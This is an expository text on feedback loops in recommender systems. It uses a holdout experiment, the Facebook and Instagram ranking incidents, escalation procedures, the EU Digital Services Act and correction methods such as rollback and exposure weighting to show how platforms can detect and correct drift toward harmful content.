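*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports one of the few large experiments to follow a live feed after an intervention ended. The experiment ran on a Chinese short-video service with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the service tried to reduce late-night viewing with short videos in which 28 celebrities told people to go to sleep. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

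The researchers compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. The campaign backfired, with people in the first group using the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall during that week. Eight weeks after the campaign, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

Their recommendations changed too. Games had made up 3.92% of recommended videos. In relative terms, their share was 3.85% higher during the campaign and 3.89% higher over the following eight weeks, while the share for books was about 2.4% lower in both periods. The largest gains were in categories that people with a strong interest in celebrities had already tended to watch.

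Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people too little entertainment of this kind. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it had little evidence that they would like them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the model kept using it after the bonus ended. If this explanation is right, a feedback loop can keep a category small as well as make it grow.

The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the changes. The evidence that the model's learning carried them forward is weaker. Luo and colleagues argue that a passing novelty would not have altered so many categories for so long, and they also consider whether the celebrities acted as advertising. To separate the recommender's behaviour from the users', they split viewing into two parts:

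share played = share recommended × rate at which people played what they were shown

The recommendations shifted towards related categories, and people became more likely to play videos in almost every category. This could be because the recommender was matching videos to people better, or because people had become keener on the app and their clicks then changed their recommendations. Some of the shift might also come from the time of day, because people were watching more at night and the recommender takes the hour into account. Both groups used a model that kept learning, so the experiment couldn't fully separate these explanations.

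The results partly support the simulations, since a brief change in what people saw altered their feeds for weeks. But they don't show runaway growth. The extra share for games was about the same size after the campaign as during it, and the effect on total use fell from about 2% to 1% or less, then was too small to distinguish from zero after the sixth week.

### Comparing with a frozen model

The invented service can separate the explanations better if it froze a copy of its model before the alarm. Suppose that when the dieting share was 2.0%, engineers copied the model, stopped the copy from learning and used it to serve a random 1% of users. This holdout group receives no later model updates but has the same app, scoring weights, filters and supply of videos as everyone else.

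Two months later, the dieting share is 4.0% on the live feed and 2.5% in the holdout:

learning since the freeze: 4.0% − 2.5% = 1.5 points

everything that reached both groups: 2.5% − 2.0% = 0.5 points

On these figures, 15 million of the 20 million extra views a day come from what the live model has learned. The other 5 million come from new videos, changed tastes, new users or an edit that affected both groups.

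This works only if the figures are precise. By the formula used earlier for labelled views, distinguishing 2.5% from 2.0% takes about 13,800 labels in each group. With 1,140 labels in each group, which were enough to detect the doubling, the 0.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why the split is uncertain

This comparison would have two problems even with perfect measurements. One is that the frozen model goes stale. It has not been trained on videos uploaded since the freeze, so it may rank them badly or hardly show them. If many of the new videos are about dieting, the holdout's share stays low for that reason. Suppose a model trained on these videos, but not on the live feed's clicks, would have shown a share of 3.0%. Then only 1.0 point of the rise comes from the loop.

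The other problem is that holdout users share creators and content with everyone else. Creators earn 99% of their views from the live feed. If that feed promotes extreme dieting videos, creators make more of them, and some reach the holdout. People outside the holdout can also send links to friends inside it. Suppose this adds 0.3 points to the holdout's share. The live model then caused 1.8 points of the rise, including some that the comparison counted as a change in the outside world.

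| Assumption | Due to the live model's learning | Due to other causes |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison is exact | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Staleness lowered the holdout's share by 0.5 points | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| Creators and sharing raised the holdout's share by 0.3 points | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |

The errors work in opposite directions and may partly cancel out, but staff can't assume they do, so they should report a range, here 1.0 to 1.8 points, and say which assumptions produce each end.

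Engineers can reduce the staleness problem by keeping several frozen copies, for example from a day, a week and a month ago. They can also compare the two feeds using only videos uploaded before the freeze, although this leaves out what the live model has learned about newer ones. To limit the influence of shared creators, the company could freeze the model for a whole language, since most creators share a language with their viewers. But it would have only a few languages to compare, and could mistake a local fashion in one of them for an effect of the model.

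### Experiments when predictions change the outcome

A recommender also influences the behaviour that engineers use to judge its predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in a simulated hospital. An algorithm predicts which patients will have to return unexpectedly within 30 days, and doctors can give a patient a follow-up appointment after five days. If doctors trust the algorithm, they give more appointments to the patients with the highest predicted risk.

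Suppose the algorithm flags 100 patients. Without extra care, 40 of them would return, but the appointments prevent 20 of those returns. The hospital's records now show that only 20% of the flagged patients came back, so the algorithm appears less accurate because doctors acted on it. Feng and colleagues therefore define accuracy separately for each treatment, as the accuracy the hospital would measure if every patient received that treatment. To estimate this, the hospital can adjust for each patient's chance of getting an appointment or assign appointments at random.

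They also show that the choice of standard matters. A hospital could require good accuracy on average, good accuracy within each named group of patients, or no overconfident predictions for any kind of patient. The last standard is the strictest and can speed up detection, but its alarms are harder to interpret because the fault may affect very few people or may have existed from the start. Combining the three standards with the two sources of data gives six monitoring procedures, which performed differently in simulations.

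On a feed, the error is usually the opposite. A recommender that predicts many clicks for a video places it high on the screen, which helps produce those clicks, so the prediction looks accurate even while the feed is drifting.

The invented service could get round this by shuffling the videos it had already chosen to show, for a small fraction of requests, and then comparing click rates. It would need about 8,150 views each of dieting videos and other videos to distinguish a 6% click rate from a 5% one. If both kinds get 5% when their positions are random, placement was producing the difference. If the gap remains, people do click more on dieting videos, and the loop is amplifying that preference. The company should leave out teenagers and anyone whose share of dieting videos is already high, because shuffling would sometimes move these videos up their screens.

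A different experiment can show whether the live feed has changed people's tastes. After two months, the company could show the live and holdout groups the same short list of ordinary and dieting videos in the same order, again leaving out those vulnerable users. Because the list is identical, any difference in what the groups watch comes from the people in them. If the live group watches more of the dieting videos, two months of recommendations have changed what they choose, and going back to the old model won't immediately undo that.

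## Deciding who inside the company is told and who can act

Tracing a rise to its cause can take weeks, and someone has to decide what the feed shows in the meantime. At the invented service, an engineer may know within hours that the share of dieting content has doubled, but only an executive can authorise a response. The company therefore needs to decide in advance who is told about a problem and who can pause the model without asking anyone else. At least one person needs to be in both groups, because an alarm doesn't help users if nobody who receives it can act.

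### Deadlines based on harm

If extreme-dieting videos' share of 1 billion daily views rises by two percentage points, they get 20 million extra views a day, or about 833,000 an hour. The company can use that rate to set its deadlines for responding to alarms. A customary deadline such as "one working day" isn't based on the rate, so an alarm on a Friday evening could wait until Monday evening, by which time the videos would have had 60 million extra views.

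The specification for the invented feed tolerates a share of up to 2.5%, which is 5 million views a day above the 2% reference. Suppose the company decides that someone must act before an incident has added 5 million views:

hours to act = 5 million / [(share − 2%) × 1 billion / 24]

| Dieting share | Extra views an hour | Hours to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 250,000 | 20 |
| 3% | 417,000 | 12 |
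| 4% | 833,000 | 6 |
| 12% | 4.2 million | 1.2 |

The company can base its severity levels on this table. An incident's severity level determines whom the company calls and how fast they must act. The figure of 5 million is a choice, since no research establishes how many extra views are acceptable, but the company can at least debate it before an incident and then apply it consistently.

These hours are counted from the alarm, but the harm starts earlier. If raters label one sample a day, a sudden doubling may have added 20 million views before anyone knows. A slow rise is worse. In the earlier example of a 60-day climb to 4%, the feed has shown about 60 million extra dieting videos by the time the alarm goes off, on about day 19. The share that day is only 2.6%, so under the table staff would still have most of a day to respond. The company should add a trigger for the running total, so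 that 50 million extra views count as urgent however slowly they built up. It should also add one for concentration, because the total doesn't show when 500,000 people are getting 42 dieting videos a day.

### An escalation table

The procedure below is a proposal for the invented service. Its deadlines assume a sudden rise to 4%, and the figures in brackets are the extra views since the alarm. The on-call engineer is the person on duty to answer alarms. The safety team works for the head of policy, who owns the specification.

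| Who | Trigger | Deadline | Information received | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Any alarm on the dieting share | 15 minutes (0.2 million) | The share, the total number of recorded views and the latest changes | Pause model updates and undo the latest release |
| Model owner | The engineer finds no measurement error | 1 hour (0.8 million) | Change logs, slices and the frozen model's results | Roll back the model or its weights to any earlier version |
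| Safety team | The share is above 2.5%, or exposure is concentrated in a few users | 2 hours (1.7 million) | The spread of exposure across users, and a sample of the videos | Order a temporary demotion, keep a pause in force and veto releases |
| Product head | The safety team orders a stop | 4 hours (3.3 million) | The likely cause, the possible remedies and their cost in watch time | Assign staff, choose among remedies the safety team accepts and appeal to the chief executive |
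| Compliance officer | Extra views reach 5 million, or someone asks to overrule the safety team | 6 hours (5 million) | The full incident record, including disagreements | Warn the board, with no control over the feed |
| Board | The share is still above 2.5% after a day, or the chief executive has overruled the safety team | 24 hours (20 million) | Extra views so far, who decided what, and the objections | Overrule anyone and change the limit |

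The most junior person in the table can act first because a pause is easy to reverse. Researchers at ByteDance found that accuracy fell quickly when they withheld updates, but a few hours of slightly worse predictions are worth accepting if the alarm is real. A pause stops the model from learning more of the same habit, but leaves the share at 4%. To bring the share down, someone has to roll the system back to an earlier version or demote the videos.

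People should receive the information they need for the actions they can take. The engineer needs the change log, which would be useless to the board. Directors who see only "4% of views" may think the problem trivial, so they also need the number of extra views and the number of heavily exposed users. Everyone above the engineer should hear only about alarms that have passed a basic check, or they will start ignoring alarms.

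### Facebook's ranking failure of 2021–22

Facebook's staff quickly noticed one serious ranking fault and rated it as high severity, but took months to fix it. The main account is The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which draws on a leaked internal report.

A fault entered Facebook's software in 2019 and had no noticeable effect for about two years. In October 2021, engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The feed was distributing posts from accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation instead of demoting them, and these accounts' views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

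Facebook graded the incident a level-one "site event", one step below the grade it keeps for emergencies such as a global outage. According to the internal report, up to half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk. This presumably means that up to half of views passed through the faulty ranking, since it is hard to believe that half of them showed harmful posts.

Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, said that staff had detected inconsistencies in demotion five times, coinciding with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He said the fault had no "meaningful, long-term impact" on those metrics and did not affect posts that qualified for deletion. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, notes that Osborne also said, without giving data, that very few posts are eligible for such ranking changes.

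The 30% figure and Meta's reply could both be accurate. If repeat offenders normally received 0.1% of views on a feed with 1 billion views a day, a 30% rise would take them to 0.13%. That is 300,000 extra views a day, far too few to show up in the total. Without the starting share, nobody outside Meta can work out how much extra misinformation people saw. Carpenter also points out that it is unknown how many posts were involved and which kinds gained most.

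Detection seems to have worked once the surge began. A regular check that demotion was still working might have found the fault sooner, though there may have been nothing to find before October. Diagnosis was slower, taking about five months. An intermittent fault is hard to trace, and reverting to the previous month's software would not have removed a fault introduced in 2019. Staff would have needed authority to limit these posts in some other way while they looked for the cause. Neither account reports whether anyone had that authority or asked to use it.

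Facebook gave the incident a high severity grade but did not tell its users. The public found out through the leak on 31 March, almost three weeks after the repair. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that such bugs are inevitable in a large system, but that outsiders have no way of knowing when one occurs.

### Violent videos on Instagram Reels in 2025

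On 26 February 2025, people in several countries publicly reported that Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, was showing them one violent video after another. Meta first commented publicly the next day, when it apologised and said it had fixed an error that led Instagram to recommend videos it should not have. It gave no details of the error, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*.

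Some of the best clues came from people with no access to Meta's systems. Matthew Furman, a student in Arizona who ran more than 40 pages of graphic content, told CBS News that posts from months earlier suddenly went viral that day. He estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers and concluded that Instagram had changed its algorithm. He was guessing, but more uploads wouldn't make old videos spread again, so his account points to a change in ranking or filtering rather than in supply.

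Meta has not explained what the error was, and the reports do not establish when it began, how many people it affected or who approved the fix. It is also unclear whether an internal alarm went off before users complained. Meta's staff may already have been working on the problem for hours, so the order of public events doesn't prove that users noticed it first.

Meta also did not make clear in its statement what level of violence it regards as normal. Users told CBS News that they had seen unwanted violent videos both before and after 26 February. In the following weeks, CBS News found more than 300 accounts that Instagram recommended even though it had already flagged some of their posts as sensitive. An alarm that only compares today's recommendations with last week's would treat all of this as normal.

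In the invented service, complaints should start the same procedure as a rise in the measured share. If the support team receives an unusual number of messages about one kind of video, it should be able to call the on-call engineer without first persuading the product team that the problem is real.

### The 2018 change to Facebook's ranking

Facebook also has a well-documented case in which the ranking did what its designers intended. In January 2018, it reorganised the News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would improve people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, cites internal documents showing that Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares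 throughout 2017.

According to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff built the first version of the formula in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and combined the answers with experiments and their own judgement. A like was worth 1 point, any reaction emoji, including the angry one, 5 points, and a "significant" comment 30 points. A comment needed only about five different words to be significant, so a short insult could earn the full 30 points. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers.

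A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had run three tests of the formula, at various strengths, on some of its users before the launch. Such tests can't show how publishers and politicians will behave once the whole service rewards comments.

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. In November, an internal memo reported that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, and that this was true well beyond BuzzFeed. By April 2019, a Polish political party had told researchers that, by its social media team's estimate, the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%.

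Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and political parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their own tone. A Facebook spokesman also argued that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The user surveys are stronger evidence because Facebook ran them itself and their results matched what the publishers and parties described.

The company responded to different problems at very different speeds:

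| Problem | Starting point | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer daily Android users in India | Staff found it in April 2018 | A mix with more video, in 11 countries by the end of September 2018 | 5 months |
| Reshares spreading harmful and false posts | A data scientist proposed a fix in April 2019 | A smaller boost for reshares of civic and health posts, in spring 2020 | About a year |
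| The same boost on other posts | Staff proposed extending the fix in April 2020 | Wider tests of a similar change for political posts, in August 2021 | 16 months |
| An angry reaction worth five likes | The launch in January 2018 | A weight of zero, planned for about 1 October 2020 | Nearly 33 months |

Of the four cases, the quickest response was to a loss of users. This doesn't prove motive, since four cases are few and daily users are much easier to count than outrage. But it is consistent with New America's *Meta's Missteps*, which interprets the leaked papers as showing that the company acts quickly on technical failures and bad press but doesn't reward staff for anticipating problems.

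The April 2020 proposal is a clear example of staff who could inform but not act. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed several changes to Zuckerberg, including removing the boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Early tests on civic and health posts had shown that reducing the boost helped limit false content. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In effect, MSI had become a guardrail metric that protected the behaviour her team was trying to correct.

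Former and serving executives disagree about what such decisions show. Brian Boland, who spent more than a decade at Facebook, told CBS News that the company chose growth when the choice mattered most. Fortune (2021) reported that Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, denied that the company had put engagement above safety.

All reactions still had equal weight in December 2019. Facebook later cut the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in July 2020 staff proposed zero. They had consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Metz doesn't identify who gave final approval. Even at zero, people could push a post up the feed by arguing beneath it, because comments continued to count.

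### Who should hold the power to stop

Product owners are usually the quickest to act because they know the system and control it. They are well suited to handling a failure like the one on Reels, which was bad for users and embarrassing for the company. But they are a poor choice for a case like the 2018 change, which slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, because it was a success by the measures the product team was responsible for.

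An independent safety team with the power to stop the recommender could have forced a decision in 2020. Facebook's integrity staff had test results and a specific proposal, and lacked only the authority to carry it out. Other decisions also had to go to Zuckerberg. That same month, according to TIME, another team brought him a plan to demote pages that accounted for 64% of misinformation views from pages but only 19% of all page views. If the chief executive must approve each such demotion, the company can't meet a six-hour deadline.

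But independence from the product team isn't enough, because other departments have their own interests. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes leaked documents about two such cases. In 2019 Facebook dropped an update meant to favour high-quality news because it feared accusations of bias against conservatives. In 2020 the public relations department and the News Feed's policy team appear to have blocked a fix for highly partisan recommendations. Facebook had earlier denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party. BuzzFeed News likewise reported, based on internal documents and interviews with 14 current and former employees, that the policy team had obstructed moderation decisions and delayed product launches.

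These were vetoes over corrections. The invented company should allow vetoes over releases, but no department should be able to veto a temporary safety measure while the feed is above its limit. The head of policy should not also be responsible for lobbying or the press. The safety team can make mistakes too, such as demoting recovery videos along with dieting ones, so its orders should expire after seven days unless it renews them with fresh evidence.

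Automatic triggers avoid internal politics. During Facebook's ranking failure, a trigger based on the number of views repeat offenders received could have capped their reach each time the surge returned, even though nobody knew the cause. Facebook has used similar prepared measures. Around the 2020 election, it limited the spread of potentially harmful posts before reviewers had assessed them, and a representative told Fortune (2021) that the measures changed when the company's signals did. It is unclear whether software or staff made those changes.

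A trigger can only enforce a limit that someone has already set. In 2018, Facebook had no limit on how much anger its feed could reward, and it was trying to increase the comments it counted. Triggers also respond to false readings, such as the jump caused by the faulty classifier update described earlier. An automatic action should therefore be small, temporary and easy to undo.

The safety team should hold the main power to stop, with an automatic trigger as a backstop. On the invented feed, if the share is at 4% and nobody decides within six hours, software should pause model updates and apply a temporary demotion. The safety team then decides whether to continue, and the product team carries out the repair. If the product head appeals, the measure stays in place until the chief executive decides. The chief executive can lift it only in writing, with a reason and an end date, and with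 copies to the compliance officer and the board.

This procedure might not have changed Zuckerberg's answer in April 2020, but it would have required him to state, in a document his board would read, how much extra exposure to false posts he was accepting and in exchange for how much engagement.

### What Article 41 adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires part of this structure. Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services, and they must have a compliance function. *DSA Recital 99*, part of the law's explanatory introduction, says this function should be independent of the company's operations and its officers should have the knowledge and experience to monitor compliance.

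Under Article 41, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the head of compliance reports directly to the management body, the people who run or oversee the company. The head may warn them about breaches of the law and about the risks that platforms must assess under Article 34. The company cannot remove the head without their prior approval.

A product head therefore can't stop the compliance officer from reaching the management body, or dismiss an officer who complains. The protection is weaker when the management body made the disputed decision, because the same people can approve the officer's dismissal. Direct access may also add little. Stepanov had already reached Facebook's chief executive, so a compliance officer would have helped mainly by telling other directors what the chief executive had decided.

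Article 41 does not give the head of compliance the power to pause a model or veto a release. That limit is worth keeping, because an officer who ordered rollbacks would later have to judge whether those orders complied with the law. But a platform could meet the article's requirements even if only the people responsible for growth could stop the feed.

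## Correcting the system and checking that it worked

A temporary demotion gives staff at the invented service time to look for the cause of the rise. To remove the cause, they need a correction that suits it. The speeds in this table are rough estimates for the invented service.

| Correction | Speed | What it reaches | Main side effect | Can staff undo it? | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a product feature, such as autoplay | Minutes | Everyone who uses it | People lose a feature they like | Yes | A fault inside that feature |
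| Filter or demote dieting videos | Minutes | Only videos the classifier recognises | Harmless videos lose views | Yes, but creators don't get the lost views back | A wave of new videos, or an unknown cause |
| Restore old settings or code | Minutes | The whole feed | Other recent edits may disappear too | Yes | An edited weight or a faulty release |
| Restore an old model | Minutes to hours | The whole feed | Worse predictions for new videos | Yes, if staff save the current model | A faulty model refresh |
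| Pause learning | Minutes | Future changes only | Predictions go out of date | Yes | A feedback loop, or corrupt data in the logs |
| Change the weights | Days, with an A/B test | The whole feed | Other topics move up or down | Yes, though creators may have adapted | A formula that rewards the wrong reactions |
| Clean the training data | Days to weeks | Models trained afterwards | Real preferences may disappear with the errors | Only if staff keep the original data | False clicks or faulty records |
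| Retrain for a different objective | Weeks to months | The whole feed | Watch time may fall, and new faults may appear | Slowly | An objective that conflicts with the intended behaviour |

If the rise comes from a launch in a new country or from changed tastes, there is no earlier state to restore. The company then has to limit what it shows, and a limit for each person is often gentler than a general demotion. In the earlier example of concentrated exposure, 5% of users get 42 dieting videos a day out of 100, and everyone else gets 2. A cap of 10 a day brings the overall share down from 4% to

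0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%

and leaves the other 95% of users' feeds alone.

Demotion is quick, but it repeats the classifier's mistakes. The classifier described earlier recognises 80% of dieting videos and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If dieting videos actually make up 4% of views, it flags dieting videos that account for 3.2% of all views and harmless ones that account for 0.96%. Almost a quarter of the demoted views would therefore come from harmless videos, perhaps including some about recovery. Halving the views of everything flagged would reduce the dieting share only to about 2.4%, because the dieting videos that the classifier misses keep all their views.

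Pausing learning can require stopping more than one update process. In the system that Yu and colleagues designed, servers use idle processors to keep refreshing the model from recent requests, and a full update arrives periodically, for example every hour. If an engineer stopped only the full updates, the model would keep learning from recent requests.

Restoring a model can be harder still. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a model may depend on particular input definitions, data transformations and embedding indexes. It recommends recording all of these for every release and restoring them together. Otherwise, engineers could restore last month's model but leave this month's index in place, and the model would search for candidates among embeddings that are incompatible with it.

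If a single input signal is causing the problem, engineers can sometimes remove it without changing the model. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a system that changes a signal in small steps while the model stays live. If monitored measures pass a safety threshold, the system can pause or reverse the change, and restoring the signal requires no retraining.

### Why an old model drifts again

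In the feedback-loop example, people click on 6% of the dieting videos they see and 5% of the others, and four retrainings raise the dieting share from 2% to about 4%. If engineers restore the model from before those retrainings, the share returns to 2%. But people still click on dieting videos at a higher rate than on others, so four more retrainings raise the share to about 4% again.

This is a favourable case because it assumes that the restored model learns only from clicks on its own recommendations. If the next retraining instead uses logs from just before the restoration, when dieting videos had 4.1% of views, it would immediately raise the share to 4.8%, leaving the problem worse than before the model was restored.

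Restoring an old model may not bring back the old feed, even if the model isn't retrained. Its inputs include each user's current viewing history, which now contains more dieting videos, and each video's current view and like counts. In the earlier replay example, last month's model showed 2.5% dieting videos when engineers gave it this month's requests. Creators who have learned that dieting videos get views will also keep uploading them. The sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied lasted about a week, and people's recommendations still differed eight weeks later.

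Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) explain in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* why retraining on logged reactions recreates the loop. Engineers usually pool the data from every round and treat the rounds as independent, although what the model learned in earlier rounds determined what people saw in later ones. Suppose one person likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to recommend drama to both, both rate it highly, so it recommends more drama and never learns how they differ. A restored model that trains the same way can repeat this mistake.

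### Stopping the regrowth

The simplest way to stop the regrowth on the invented feed is to cancel the click advantage. If the company multiplies clicks on dieting videos by a factor a before each retraining, then

new odds = old odds × (6 / 5) × a

With a = 5/6, retraining leaves the odds unchanged, so a feed at 4.1% stays at 4.1%. To return the feed to 2% and keep it there, the company has to restore the old model as well as change the factor. Alternatively, it can keep the current model and set a to 0.7, which brings the share down to about 2.1% after four retrainings. It would then have to raise a to 5/6 to stop the share falling further.

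The factor of 5/6 works only while the click rates stay at 6% and 5%. If people start clicking on 7% of dieting videos, the factor is too weak and the share of dieting videos grows by about a sixth with each retraining.

Krauth and colleagues propose a more general correction, which weights each training example using the probability that the recommender would show the item, given what it had already learned. The recommender can calculate this probability itself. They prove that the method breaks the feedback loop if their assumptions hold. In their simulations, it also improved predictions more than earlier corrections did, but they did not test it on a live service.

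A crude version for the invented feed would use clicks per view instead of the number of clicks, and multiply each click rate by that kind of video's share of uploads:

share = (2% × 6) / (2% × 6 + 98% × 5) = 2.4%

The share of dieting videos stays at 2.4% however often the model retrains, because the number of views no longer affects the result. People still see slightly more of what they click on, but this effect doesn't grow with each retraining. If the click rate on dieting videos rose to 7%, their share would rise once, to 2.8%, and stay there.

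But if creators have meanwhile doubled dieting videos' share of uploads to 4%, the same formula gives 4.8%. The company would then need to keep a demotion or cap in place until uploads fell, even though it had fixed the loop.

Another option is to show some videos regardless of past clicks. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes methods that add a controlled amount of informed randomness, so that the model also learns about items it would otherwise leave out. In the earlier example, where half the feed always contained 2% dieting videos, their overall share settled at about 2.5%. Randomness makes some recommendations worse, and Jiang and colleagues found that a little of it could speed up drift in one of their simulated systems. For the invented feed, it is better to correct for exposure first and keep the 2.5% limit in force.

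### Automatic correction and human approval

When dieting content's share is 4%, the feed produces about 833,000 extra views of it for every hour that staff wait for approval. Software can act within minutes, and some companies already let it reverse releases.

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes safeguards that the company added to Michelangelo, its machine-learning platform, in the first half of 2025. In more than 75% of critical online uses, engineers first run a new model on live requests without using its answers. The new model then gets a small part of the traffic. If error rates, response times or processor loads pass their thresholds, the software restores the last good version.

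Those triggers would miss the invented incident, because a feed that shows 4% dieting videos can respond just as fast as one that shows 2%. The company would have to add the dieting share to them. If a new model received 1% of traffic, it would produce about 417,000 views an hour. By the earlier formula, about 315,000 labelled views for each version are enough to detect a rise in the dieting share from 2% to 2.1%. A classifier could therefore detect that rise within an hour, if the views were independent and the classifier made the same errors on both versions.

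Automatic rollback will sometimes reverse a harmless release. In an older post about its ordinary software releases, Uber accepts these occasional false positives as "better safe than sorry". That makes sense when the previous version works well, but less so when the world has changed and the previous version has become inaccurate.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested this trade-off on 13 data streams, none of them from a recommender. Their program retrained a model only when it had detected a change, had enough labelled data and had measured a fall in accuracy. The new model first handled one in five cases, then all of them if it did well enough. The program kept the old model available in case it needed to switch back.

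Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When one retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction, removing the trial stages, which also made rollback impossible, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. With larger retraining penalties, the full program beat three simpler policies on four streams. It also retrained much less often before any real change had occurred. But on a stream with deliberately corrupted data, where rollback should have been most useful, the program did roll back and still did worse than policies that simply retrained.

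Delay may be part of the reason, since a full cycle took about 6,390 observations with the default settings, 3,700 of them in the trial stages. Repeated checks also raised the risk of a false rollback, for the same reason that repeated testing produces false alarms. This is evidence against reversing every model automatically, but it has limited bearing on the dieting limit. The score combined correct predictions with a penalty for each response but did not measure harm, and a model can predict clicks better while showing twice as many dieting videos.

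Sadeghian and colleagues' method for handling corrupt data would work well for a feed. Their program rolls back only after several corrupt readings in a row, then blocks retraining until 200 consecutive observations have been clean or a time limit expires. In the invented feed, missing logs could produce a reading of 3.9% when nothing had changed, so the software should check that the total number of recorded views is normal before it demotes anything.

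People can also manipulate an automatic trigger. If user reports count towards it, rival creators could report recovery videos as extreme dieting until the software demoted those videos. The company should base the trigger on views and random labelled samples, and treat a surge of reports as a reason to call an engineer.

The invented company could reasonably automate the rollback of a release that is still on trial, in addition to the automatic pause and temporary demotion already proposed. People should approve changes to the weights, training data or objective, because those changes affect every topic and waiting a few hours for approval rarely matters when a correction takes days to prepare.

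### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Facebook prepared 63 "break glass" measures for the 2020 US election. On 5 November, two days after the vote, it confirmed that it was temporarily demoting election misinformation and limiting the spread of election livestreams, according to Axios' *Facebook confirms new steps to curb election misinformation* (2020). It also gave more weight to a news publisher quality score that normally played a minor role in ranking. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reported that Facebook did not plan to keep this change for long.

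Most of the public detail about Meta's "break glass" measures comes from a leaked memo by investigators for the congressional committee on the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The memo describes 12 of the measures. Jackson (2024) summarises it in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* and discloses that he co-wrote it.

| Measure | After the election | After 6 January |
|---|---|---|
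| Demote likely hate speech and incitement in proportion to the software's confidence | Withdrawn in early December | Reinstated |
| Demote posts with keywords for claims of voter fraud | Withdrawn on 30 November | Reinstated until the end of January |
| Demote posts by users who repeatedly shared false content | Withdrawn in December | Reinstated temporarily |
| Demote videos from news publishers with low quality scores | Kept | Kept |
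| Leave groups less than 21 days old out of recommendations | Kept | Kept, as far as the public knows |

Frances Haugen, a former employee who gave internal documents to Congress, accused Facebook of switching off safety measures after the 2020 US election to favour growth. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described an internal spreadsheet showing that as many as 22 measures had been withdrawn. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, gave the company's answer in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021). He wrote that Facebook had responded to specific signals, such as spikes in reported content, and had turned some measures off "responsibly and gradually" as those signals returned to earlier levels. He said it had kept many others on until the inauguration, and called it absurd to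 blame the Capitol attack on how Facebook had handled these measures.

The best data on exposure come from *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between outside academics and Meta staff. It covers about 1 billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Views of widely shared misinformation fell from about 50 million a day at the start to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the vote, fell again during November and rose as Facebook withdrew measures in December.

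This pattern fits the view that the measures worked and that Facebook withdrew them too early, but it doesn't prove it. The decline began in July, well before the first intensive period of measures in October. Political events changed from week to week, and González-Bailón and colleagues had no comparison group. They asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them. They also found that Facebook's usual policy of demoting repeat offenders covered pages and groups, but individual users started 89% of the chains of reshares that fact-checkers had rated false.

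Using a different dataset, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Several measures were off for some weeks of that period, so the figure doesn't isolate their effect. Lower exposure also doesn't establish that people were less misled. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* that exposure was concentrated and had no effects on attitudes.

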